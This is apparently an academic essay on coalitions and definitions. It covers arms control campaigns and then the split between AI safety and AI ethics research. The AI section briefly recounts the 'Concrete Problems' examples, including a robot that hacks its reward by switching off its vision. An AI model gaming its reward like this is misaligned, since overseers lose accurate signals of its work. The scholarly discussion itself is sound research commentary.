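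When a coalition collapses, its members can still continue their separate work. If the river alliance gave up the phrase "clean river" and dissolved, the anglers could go on restocking trout and the conservation groups could go on counting insects. But they could no longer achieve things that required them to work together, such as passing a law. Researchers on effectiveness were not trying to pass a law, so losing their common term probably harmed them less.

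### When the dissenters have already left

A coalition with a clear definition may look united because those who disliked it are gone. Memorial Sloan-Kettering, a large cancer centre in New York, shifted from immunology to molecular biology during the 1980s. An outsider told Fujimura that the centre was now moving "in lockstep". But its new head, himself a molecular biologist, had replaced the old leadership with other molecular biologists. The new leaders' unity is therefore little evidence of whether the package had persuaded the old ones.

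Changes in research funding can remove dissenters more quietly. While spending on oncogenes grew, the National Cancer Institute cut chemotherapy research by about 30% over six years. Its director said the cut was made on scientific grounds and that some of the work was no longer needed. A chemotherapy researcher who lost a grant and left the field would not appear in any later survey of cancer researchers' beliefs.

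Counting a coalition's members only from the day they vote on a definition can be badly misleading. Suppose the nine hopeful organisations spend a year drafting a definition, and the four that cannot accept a measure of 50 leave before the vote. The remaining five then adopt it unanimously. A researcher who began observing on the day of the vote would record a stable coalition and miss the loss of almost half its members. The count should therefore start when somebody first proposes a definition, or earlier if members could see the proposal coming.

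When a definition leads four of a coalition's nine members to leave, advocates of clarity can still argue that the remaining five are better off. The four would never have supported the measure, so they were only adding their names and may have slowed the others down. This defence is reasonable, but it concerns how well members work together, and advocates who rely on it give up the claim that a definition keeps members in the coalition. A researcher could test it by comparing how often the same five coordinated before and after the definition. Even an improvement might come from the absence of awkward colleagues rather than from the definition, so it would help to compare the five with a coalition that left its concept vague but lost similar members for another reason, such as a lack of funds.

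The arrival of cautious members would be stronger evidence, because departures cannot explain it. If organisations stay out of a vague coalition, say what wording they are waiting for, and then join within months of the coalition adopting a definition, the definition probably attracted them. A new grant or a sudden rise in public interest could also bring them in, but either should also attract organisations that had no objection to the old wording.

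### What each view predicts

All four views allow for some departures, so counting them will rarely show which view is right. If the farmers' union left over a nitrate limit, a defender of vagueness could say that the limit had ruled out the union's reading of a clean river. A follower of Star could say that the limit had forced farmers to work differently, and an advocate of clarity could say that the union had never intended to help. The departure would count against only the theory of shared beliefs, and only if researchers had classed the limit as secondary in advance.

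Researchers can learn more from who leaves, who joins and what the remaining members do next. Before the coalition changes the definition, they would need to record how each member interprets the concept, what it believes and what the new wording would require of it.

| View | Membership after refinement | Tactics after refinement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness holds coalitions together | Members whose reading the new wording rules out leave, and few others replace them. | Members who lost the argument work against the measure, even if they stay on the list. | Members whose reading has gone stay and help, although the new wording binds them. |
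| Shared beliefs hold coalitions together | Members stay if only secondary beliefs are at stake, and some leave if the policy core is. | Allies keep coordinating after a change of detail, and work against one another after a change to the core. | Members who share the core leave over a detail, or a change to the core drives out nobody who rejects it. |
| Groups can cooperate without agreeing on a definition | Members stay while each can use its own version, and leave or drift away if one group's version becomes compulsory and disrupts their work. | Members do different things that still contribute to a common task. | A definition that only one member uses breaks up the coalition, or a compulsory one that disrupts members' work causes no trouble. |
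| A clear definition strengthens a coalition | Cautious organisations join, which may make up for the hopeful ones that leave. | Members divide up the work, check one another's promises and coordinate more than before. | No cautious organisation joins, and those that stay coordinate no better than they did under the vague concept. |

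## Do members leave when a demand is made precise? Three arms campaigns

The campaigns against the nuclear arms race, cluster munitions and autonomous weapons each began with a short phrase and later needed wording that governments could vote on. Their histories are a first test of the predictions above. None offers good evidence that a large group of members left because of the new wording. The wording did affect what members had to do after they gave their support, and those requirements differed a great deal between the campaigns.

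### The nuclear freeze

In 1979 several American peace groups were calling on the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons, whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. Randall Forsberg, a doctoral student in military policy, urged them to demand this of both countries. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* recounts that she told them the great majority of Americans would then agree. She said in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral" to get people involved.

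Randall Forsberg's institute and three peace organisations published her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* in April 1980. It proposed that both superpowers freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and of the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. The campaigners had therefore refined their demand before they had much of a coalition. Some of the peace groups had asked for more than this bilateral freeze, but their leaders adopted it enthusiastically, presumably because they expected it to reach a much larger audience.

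Forsberg and the activist George Sommaripa planned the campaign for 1980 to 1984. According to Wittner's article, they meant to win over peace organisations first, then major interest groups, then "Middle America", before taking the issue into elections. The Call attracted little notice until voters in three Massachusetts state senate districts backed a freeze in November 1980. According to Meyer's *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), the movement then grew faster than even the most optimistic activists had thought possible. In June 1982 perhaps a million people demonstrated in New York.

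The demand specified which activities should stop, but not how each side would check on the other. In *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, Forsberg argued that the freeze had to be complete, partly because that would make it easier to verify by satellite and on-site inspection. She would still have let some facilities operate under special safeguards to deal with ageing weapons. Experts disagreed about whether verification would work. Steven Baker of the University of Texas questioned in The Texas Observer (1982) whether the two sides could verify a halt to warhead production.

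Members of Congress then proposed their own versions of the freeze. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution for a freeze followed by reductions. Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner responded with a resolution for a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced" levels, which President Reagan supported. Under the Jackson-Warner resolution, the United States could keep building new weapons until the two sides had agreed on lower numbers. A politician could therefore tell voters that he supported a freeze and still vote for the weapons the movement opposed. That August the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 for an alternative close to the administration's position.

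The House passed a freeze resolution on 4 May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, after weeks of debate and amendment. The best-known amendment, from Elliott Levitas of Georgia, provided that a freeze would lapse unless reductions followed within a set period. The resolution set out what the president should seek in negotiations but did not stop any weapons programme. Later that month the House released money for the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have blocked, and some members who had voted for the freeze also voted for the missile. The Senate set the freeze resolution aside in October.

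This looks more like agreement without action than like a coalition breaking up over a definition. The amendments made the demand more conditional, so a legislator gave up less by supporting it. They may have helped turn a narrow defeat into a large majority, but the Democrats had also gained more than two dozen House seats between the two votes. Rochon and Meyer, in *Coalitions and Political Movements*, consider the campaign's influence on legislation, treaties and public opinion. A campaign can influence one of these without the others, as when the campaigners won a vote in the House but didn't get a treaty.

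Activists also argued among themselves about how to present the problem. Sociologists call such a presentation a frame, an idea they have applied most extensively to social movements and collective action (Benford and Snow 2000). For *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (1993), Robert Benford studied disarmament groups in Austin, Texas. He took part in their activities, interviewed activists and read their documents, then sorted their disputes by subject. Some concerned the causes of the nuclear threat, others what to do about it, and others how to present the movement's case to win people over. For example, the groups disagreed about whether to campaign on underlying causes.

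Benford concluded that such disputes could help the movement as well as harm it. That is plausible, since a quarrel can wear people out but can also lead groups to specialise, with one speaking to churches and another to students. His study covers only one city, and groups can argue about presentation without changing the demand. The case still raises a difficulty for Sabatier's theory, because these groups worked in the same movement while disagreeing about causes, which the theory counts as part of the policy core.

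After 1983 the campaigners put more effort into elections and cutting off money for weapons. Reagan won again in 1984, and in 1987 the freeze campaign merged with SANE, an older disarmament group. The amended resolution probably did not cause much of the movement's decline. Powell's master's thesis reports survey data in which Americans' expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982, before the House vote and before the television film *The Day After* showed a nuclear attack to 100 million viewers. The movement had grown because people were afraid, so it was likely to shrink as their fear faded, regardless of how the House worded the resolution.

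Peterson describes how Reagan's White House also tried to split the coalition with "wedge issues" such as abortion, because many religious groups favoured the freeze. A Catholic who left over abortion would have left however the freeze proposal was worded. Meyer (1993) points out in *Peace Protest and Policy* that public mobilisation against American nuclear policy fluctuated enormously over four decades while the policy itself stayed relatively stable. If so, the details of a proposal are unlikely to explain much of the rise and fall in mobilisation.

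*Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, which uses surveys of American peace organisations from 1988 and 1992, found an overall shift away from bilateral frames like the freeze. The Soviet Union no longer existed by 1992, so activists had an obvious reason to stop asking two superpowers for a joint halt.

### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Armies value it because it can hit an airstrip in many places at once, as the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* explains. But many submunitions fail to go off when they land and can kill people years later.

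In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo promised a treaty against cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians". A government that owned cluster munitions could hope that this wording would not cover its own. The governments worked with the Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups that Human Rights Watch had helped to found. Several large military powers stayed out, preferring to negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), an older treaty whose members decide by consensus. The CCW's members negotiated for nearly seven weeks in 2008 but could not agree on a text.

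The Oslo group adopted its own treaty in Dublin that May. In the United Nations text, Article 2 defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It leaves out munitions that release flares, smoke or chaff (strips that confuse radar), as well as those designed to produce electrical or electronic effects. It also exempts any munition that has all five of these characteristics:

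- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Cluster munitions*, the negotiators wanted to cover every type that posed a humanitarian problem but exclude sensor-fused munitions, which carry a few relatively reliable submunitions that use infrared sensors to find a target. Germany could therefore sign and keep an artillery shell that releases two of them. A weapon that meets only four of the criteria for exclusion remains banned. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?* gives the example of a munition with fewer than ten submunitions, but ones that cannot detect and engage a single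 target.

Campaigners had entered the negotiations asking for no exceptions, but they accepted the definition, and the Coalition now calls it straightforward. They had good reason to accept it, because the exemption depended on how a weapon was built, so a manufacturer could not escape the ban by claiming a low failure rate. Among governments, Britain is the clearest case of a member changing its position. It had wanted to keep two of its cluster munitions but gave up both during the Dublin conference. The treaty also demanded less than it might have. The Coalition explains that the treaty bans no aircraft, ship or rocket launcher because most of these can also deliver munitions that remain legal.

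No government has left because of the definition, as far as the public record shows. Ninety-four governments signed the treaty in December 2008. By September 2026, it had 112 states parties, which have accepted its obligations in full, according to Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*. Vanguardia's *Revela informe que las muertes por bombas de racimo se triplicaron* adds 12 states that had signed without ratifying, which brings the total to the 124 members in Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026). Lithuania is the only member to have withdrawn. Its withdrawal took effect in March 2025, almost 17 years after the definition was settled, and its government said it needed the weapons to defend itself against the threat from Russia.

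About 30 governments joined after the wording was final, as supporters of a clear definition would expect. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them had no cluster munitions and gave up nothing by joining. The governments with the most to lose, including the United States, Russia, China and India, were never members, so counting withdrawals misses their objections.

The campaigners' tactics changed once they had a definition to enforce. The Coalition has recorded casualties since 2010 and publishes an annual report on what every country does with the weapons. It would be very hard to write such a report about "unacceptable harm". The state parties appear to have kept their promises. Human Rights Watch reports no confirmed use by any of them since 2008, and Vanguardia says 42 of them have destroyed all their declared stocks, about 1.49 million munitions.

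Cluster munitions still killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, most of them in Ukraine, the third-highest annual toll on record according to Reuters. All five governments the report names as users were outside the treaty. In The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026), the Coalition now describes the treaty as "under mounting pressure" from continued use and production, the first withdrawal and cuts to funding. The members stayed together and did what the definition required, but they could not bind the states that mattered most to the outcome.

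### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select a target and attack it without a person approving the strike. In November 2012 the US Department of Defense required such weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that campaigners now see as a rival to their own. In April 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.

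Neither phrase specifies how much human involvement is enough, but they suggest different answers. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for an hour and destroy any tank it finds. She has exercised judgment by choosing the valley, the time limit and the type of target, but it is much more doubtful that she controls the attack on the third tank it finds, which she has never seen.

Campaign groups formed an international coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, in 2013. Only five governments backed a ban at the first UN talks in 2014, according to The Verge's *Only five countries actually want to ban killer robots*. By the end of 2021, UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, counted 68 that wanted a legal instrument of some kind. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) reported that 164 states had backed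 the first General Assembly resolution on the subject. These figures can't be read as a single trend, because voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than accepting a ban does.

The detailed drafting took place in a group of government experts under the CCW, the same forum that had failed to agree on cluster munitions. Its chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, revised the draft after each round of talks and adopted a phrase that combined both vocabularies, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that delegates then had to decide, among other things, whether people could sometimes exercise this control indirectly, before the weapon selected its target. If so, the commander with the drone has probably exercised enough control.

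Successive drafts weakened the campaigners' demand. In November 2024 the draft prohibited the use of weapons that operated without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By January 2026 it required such control but did not clearly prohibit weapons that lacked it. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit prohibition and said that what the text described mattered more than the term it used. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) also focused on substance and named users' functional understanding of a weapon as a key part of meaningful human control.

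The experts adopted a final text by consensus in the first days of September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text, which no longer mentioned the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or the need for weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It still said that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* noted that the United States had sought flexibility on human judgment.

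The governments that accepted these words understood them differently. Türkiye said that references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A week later, Russia agreed that human control was important but said that states should decide its forms and methods. Austria said the text fell well below its expectations but still wanted to use it as the basis for negotiating a treaty. The Russian and Austrian statements are in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparations.

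The experts became considerably more exact about the weapon itself. They described it as one or more weapons, working together if necessary, that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. The chair explained that this depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. He also distinguished between a particular formation that soldiers have chosen and a category of target. If soldiers specify only the category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the description still covers the system. So the governments defined the weapon fairly precisely but left the duty loose, which is close to the reverse of Sunstein's judges, who agree on a verdict and leave the reasons open.

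Few governments had reason to reject such a text, since it bound them to nothing new. Support for going further also grew. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. After the September session, Human Rights Watch put the number at 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. But under the consensus rule, a majority could not open negotiations.

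Before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots jointly asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiations. The conference ended on 21 November by giving experts a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. They will also recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called this a "watered-down mandate", while the UN's disarmament chief called it a significant achievement (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

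The campaign stayed together despite the weaker wording, but did not adopt it as its own demand. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that after the conference the campaign still called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, with restrictions on the rest. This fits Star's view fairly well. Diplomats could use the weaker wording in the UN text while campaigners used a stricter version in their own work, and nobody had yet forced either group to use the other's.

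### Who wrote the wording, and where else members could go

Who wrote the wording seems to have mattered more than how precise it was. Forsberg wrote the freeze proposal to attract the public, but legislators rewrote it, and some of them wanted to use the word "freeze" without adopting the policy. Governments that wanted a treaty wrote the cluster munitions definition under constant pressure from campaigners, and no single opponent could block it. In the talks on autonomous weapons, opponents of a treaty could veto any sentence. The definition with the strictest consequences came from the forum that sceptical governments had largely avoided.

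That makes the Oslo treaty's success less surprising. If the United States and Russia had taken part with a veto, they would probably have weakened or stopped it, as happened in the CCW. The two forums are the nearest thing here to a controlled comparison, since governments discussed the same weapon in both during the same year. But governments chose which forum to rely on, and those that wanted a strict rule chose Oslo. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a clear definition from that of having willing members.

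The campaigns also differed in what governments committed to when they accepted the wording. A government that ratified the cluster munitions treaty had to destroy its stocks, and it got similar promises from others in return. The House resolution did not bind the president or restrict the weapons budget. The September text on autonomous weapons had no legal force, and the November mandate postponed deciding whether the next text would. This evidence suggests that people will agree to quite precise wording if it has few consequences, so a researcher who wants to know whether precision drives members out should look first at cases where accepting the wording means giving something up.

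Whether members leave also depends on their alternatives. A legislator who disliked Forsberg's freeze could support Jackson and Warner's. Churches and peace groups could put their effort into other causes without announcing that they had left. Governments impatient with the CCW in 2007 could join the Oslo talks, which worked because a ban could do some good without the largest military powers.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have a similar alternative to the CCW. UNA-UK thought in 2021 that conditions were right for talks outside it, and Stop Killer Robots pointed out in 2023 that no military power can veto a General Assembly decision. In October 2026, 163 states supported a General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiations. The main campaign groups still asked the CCW for a mandate in November. They may have judged that a treaty without the states that build the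 weapons would achieve too little, or wanted to try the existing forum once more before leaving it. Either way, their staying is weak evidence that the wording satisfied them.

The cluster munitions treaty shows that a coalition can define its demand exactly, impose real duties and keep nearly all its members, so precision does not always drive members away. The three campaigns cannot show how often this happens, because they are few and all grew large enough to attract scholars. Their members also differ, since a voter, a legislator and a government take on very different obligations when they support a demand, and they leave in different ways.

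The autonomous weapons talks could still be a better test, because the key refinement has not happened yet. By 2028 the experts are due to say whether the instrument should be binding, and probably to settle what human control requires. If governments that are developing such weapons then withdraw their support and the rest of the 76 stay, the wording will be a much better explanation for the split than it is in the case of the freeze.

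## Does one name join the groups that use it? AI safety and AI ethics

Unlike the members of the three arms campaigns, who shared a demand, researchers who want to prevent harm from AI often share only the name "AI safety", and many who study bias and accountability prefer "AI ethics". Their history helps show whether a shared name can bring groups together by itself, and what happens when researchers and governments define it more precisely.

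### From friendly AI to a cleaning robot

The people who first worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, had other names for their subject. According to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence opened in California in 2000, mainly to develop what its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called "friendly AI". Roman Yampolskiy wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) that he had coined "AI safety" in 2010 as short for "artificial intelligence safety engineering". He thought most of the field's top researchers had since accepted the name, though only about 100 people in the world were fully immersed in its problems.

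The name acquired a practical research agenda in June 2016, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the system produces harmful and unexpected results. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can then clean faster.
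- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot must treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, but people cannot check every decision.
- Safe exploration: the robot experiments with ways of mopping, and must not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned its methods in offices, and some of them are dangerous in a factory.

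Amodei and colleagues thought people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They also expected the five problems to become more important as AI improved. Someone afraid of superintelligence and someone who designs warehouse robots could therefore work on the same problem for different reasons. Like the cloning manuals in cancer research, the list gave newcomers specific work to do, whatever they believed.

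Their definition also left out many harms. They listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems, and wrote warmly of research on them. But a harm counts as an accident only if the designer did not expect it. If the police use face recognition to identify protesters, exactly as the seller planned, the resulting harm is not an accident under this definition.

Later writers used the name "AI safety" for different ranges of problems. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) called the name misleading because it could also cover self-driving cars. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defined the field by the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, then turned to the 2016 agenda's five problems, starting with a robot that knocks over a vase. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and Krueger wrote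 that they knew of no technical agenda that explicitly discussed AI as an existential risk at length. The 2016 agenda may have spread partly because it said little about that risk.

The concept of AI safety has since widened. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how safety researchers responded to criticism by including work on governance and on whole systems of people and machines. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) points out that the 2025 International AI Safety Report also covers malicious uses such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

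The 2016 agenda probably did not drive many ethics researchers out of AI safety, because few of them had been in it. As *Studying People to Study AI* explains, AI ethics grew out of older traditions of research on how algorithms affect society, and gained momentum when deployed AI systems began to cause visible harm. Both fields took shape from the mid-2010s, so the agenda set a boundary between two groups that were forming at the same time.

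### A broad concept and a narrower one

In *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish a manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, from an operative concept, which determines how they sort actual cases. For example, a library might say it buys good books of every kind but in practice buy only novels.

"What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?" argues that many researchers profess the Safety Conception, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. In practice, the paper argues, researchers often apply a Catastrophic Conception, which covers only or mainly catastrophic harm from future systems and so makes work on bias, privacy or misinformation look marginal.

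Their evidence comes largely from how people describe the field. Wikipedia's article first defined AI safety in terms of accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then added that the field was particularly concerned with existential risks. The Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, said it existed mainly because misaligned AI might pose the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a revised and expanded list of concrete problems, emphasised "long-term and long-tail risks" and treated fairness and ethics as related areas.

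However, definitions and mission statements are evidence of what people profess. They are stronger evidence that researchers profess two concepts than that they profess one and apply the other. Grant decisions and conference programmes would be better evidence of which concept researchers apply.

In an ethnography of the AI safety community, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) found that practitioners are generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events", as quoted by Harding and Kirk-Giannini. They also found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). Outsiders would presumably struggle to change what such a community means by "AI safety".

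Published research on AI safety seems to cover more than existential risk. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system unreliable. But they searched for AI papers that mentioned variants of "safe", "robust" or "align", so they probably included work by people who had never considered themselves AI safety researchers. They also warned that tying the name "AI safety" to existential risk could exclude researchers, mislead the public and make people who doubt such risks resist safety measures.

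Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the broad concept to guide practice too. They argue that it explains what existing safety research has in common and would help reduce harm. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, so separating the two problems hides a common cause. They conclude that AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams.

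A critic could worry that broadening the field would lead it to neglect catastrophes. Proponents of a broader field reply that research on catastrophes would lose its automatic priority but would still come first if it prevented the most harm. This assumes that funders can rank projects by the harm they would prevent. A funder can count the applicants whom a biased hiring tool rejected, but has no past cases from which to estimate the risk of human extinction, so a broad field might shift towards harms it can measure.

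Even the broad concept of AI safety leaves out some of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that questions about power, legitimacy and justice for people whom AI has harmed are often not about reducing harm. Researchers who study those questions might have little reason to call their work AI safety, however broadly others define it.

### Present harm and distant risk

The ethics side objects to what safety researchers study as well as what they call it. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared the 2016 definitions with real accidents. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its human operator was looking at a phone. Although the crash looks like a failure of safe exploration, since Uber was improving its software on public roads, American investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". They found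 that managers could review operators' behaviour but rarely did.

Raji and Dobbe concluded that researchers who focus on a system's objective or training miss the organisations around it. They also pointed to harms that occur before anyone uses a system, such as harm to the poorly paid workers who label graphic material, which a better reward function would not prevent.

The better-known charge is that AI safety is a distraction. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sets out the argument that concern about improbable catastrophes takes limited money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms, many of them in marginalised communities. On this view, those people have to wait for justice until researchers have dealt with speculative risks. Some ethics researchers add that fears of losing control of AI assume that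 it works better than it often does. That argument has probably lost some force as AI has improved, though it can still apply when an employer or government buys a poor system.

Safety researchers reply that working to prevent AI from ending civilisation is hardly a distraction, even if that outcome is fairly unlikely. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017) offers a more conciliatory answer, that present and long-term problems form a continuum and researchers can work on both. Roytburg and Miller also describe a counter-charge, that ethics researchers' calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague for an engineer to implement.

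The distraction charge depends on whether the two fields compete. If a donor who fears extinction would otherwise have given nothing to AI research, then funding safety takes no money from ethics. If a legislature has time for only one AI bill, a clause about catastrophic risk may well displace one about discrimination. Both could be true, so ethics researchers might be right that safety displaces their concerns in legislation but wrong that it takes their funding.

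The reply about extinction also has a weakness, because it depends on how likely extinction is and whether present research can make it less likely, and the two sides disagree about both.

### Do the two fields work together?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the division. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then discarded irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442. They labelled a paper pure safety or pure ethics if it matched keywords from only one list, and mixed otherwise. They labelled authors the same way, based on all their papers.

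They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group. According to their abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields, which they take as a sign that the connections are fragile.

The second figure is misleading. In the table of results, 88.1% of the shortest paths between the groups run through the best-connected 5% of authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people who write with many others, and it would exist without any division between safety and ethics.

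The 83.1% figure is sounder but covers less than it seems to. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stayed within their own group. These figures are consistent with the higher overall figure if every link joins two authors labelled either safety or ethics. For every 100 links between safety authors, there would be about 77 between ethics authors and 36 between the groups, and 177 out of 213 is 83.1%. This calculation doesn't include mixed authors, so Roytburg and Miller apparently either left them out or assigned each of them to a side.

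The authors it counts are still separated by group. If they had chosen partners regardless of group, only about half of the links would have been within a group.

The labels are also questionable. "Interpretability", "honesty" and "testing" were safety keywords, while "AI governance" and "AI regulation" were ethics keywords. A paper about explaining loan decisions to applicants could therefore count as safety research, and a paper about regulating dangerous models could count as ethics research.

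AI ethics itself does not seem to be a very close community. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were connected within five co-authorship links, slightly less than the 16.9% for pairs with one safety author and one ethics author. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, 21.5% of these mixed pairs were connected.

The study cannot show that refining "AI safety" caused the separation, because it does not compare collaboration before and after the refinement. It treats 2020 to 2025 as a single period, which began four years after the 2016 agenda. The separation could also have arisen because the researchers trained in different departments and attended different conferences. AI ethics has had two main conferences of its own since 2018, but AI safety still had none in 2021, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021).

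A second study, of different papers, also found little contact between the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score how much each of 3,555 papers engaged with the other field, and checked some of the scores themselves. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scoring counted almost any paper that did not discuss those tensions as disengaged. Someone writing about noisy data may have had no reason to mention AI ethics.

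Only 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers rejected the other field's approach outright, while 1.19% and 2.14% respectively seriously tried to connect the two. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found shared interests in explaining how AI systems work, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. As in the resilience citation study, the lack of contact could mean that the groups divide up a common task or merely that their subjects overlap. If they do have a common task, policy is a likely place to find it.

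### Agreement on policy without agreement on reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that researchers concerned with near-term problems and those concerned with long-term problems should cooperate on selected policies and leave their other disagreements open. They borrowed the idea from Sunstein and thought it suited cases where a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon.

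They suggested four areas: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, protecting public debate from disinformation, and protecting people from manipulation by systems they cannot hold to account. For instance, two researchers could support the same rule on disinformation, one to protect the next election and the other because they think a badly informed society could not manage more advanced AI.

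Stix and Maas expected a united community to have more influence. They cited scientists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles and who had stayed largely in agreement on concrete policy goals. Their opposite example was a public quarrel over nanotechnology in 2003, which reduced a complicated subject to a simple dispute between two sides. These examples make the argument plausible, but Stix and Maas chose them to illustrate it, and the quarrel may have been a symptom of deeper problems in the field.

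They also acknowledged that an agreement of this kind could break down without warning, because nobody had worked out its limits, or cut short a discussion that would have led both groups to a better policy. Like Sunstein's judges, they wanted a definite result, and they thought the worst outcome would be agreement on a vague principle such as "responsible AI", which would hide the disagreement without producing a policy.

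Military AI is the best example of such cooperation, but the cooperation began before the proposal. Stix and Maas noted that activists, lawyers and institutions with both perspectives, including the Future of Life Institute, had already worked together on the issue for years. The later progress in the autonomous weapons talks therefore shows that such cooperation can last, but not that their article caused it.

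There is less evidence of wider agreement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that, among papers that seriously tried to connect the fields, 13 of 38 safety papers and one of 21 ethics papers discussed public oversight. Few papers that engaged with the other field discussed whether competition between developers undermines precautions, but those that did largely agreed that it does. These figures measure what researchers publish, and two groups could lobby for the same law without citing each other.

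The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has tried to join AI safety and AI ethics by including both in its name. Roytburg and Miller welcomed this but complained that even its calls for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

### Governments drop the word "safety"

Governments began setting up AI safety institutes in 2023 and started to rename them in 2025. The British institute dropped its work on bias and freedom of speech when it became the AI Security Institute. "Security" usually suggests protection against malicious people, which Amodei and colleagues had treated as separate from accidents. But the institute's work remained broader than that. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control, with Anthropic and the Canadian AI Safety Institute among the partners.

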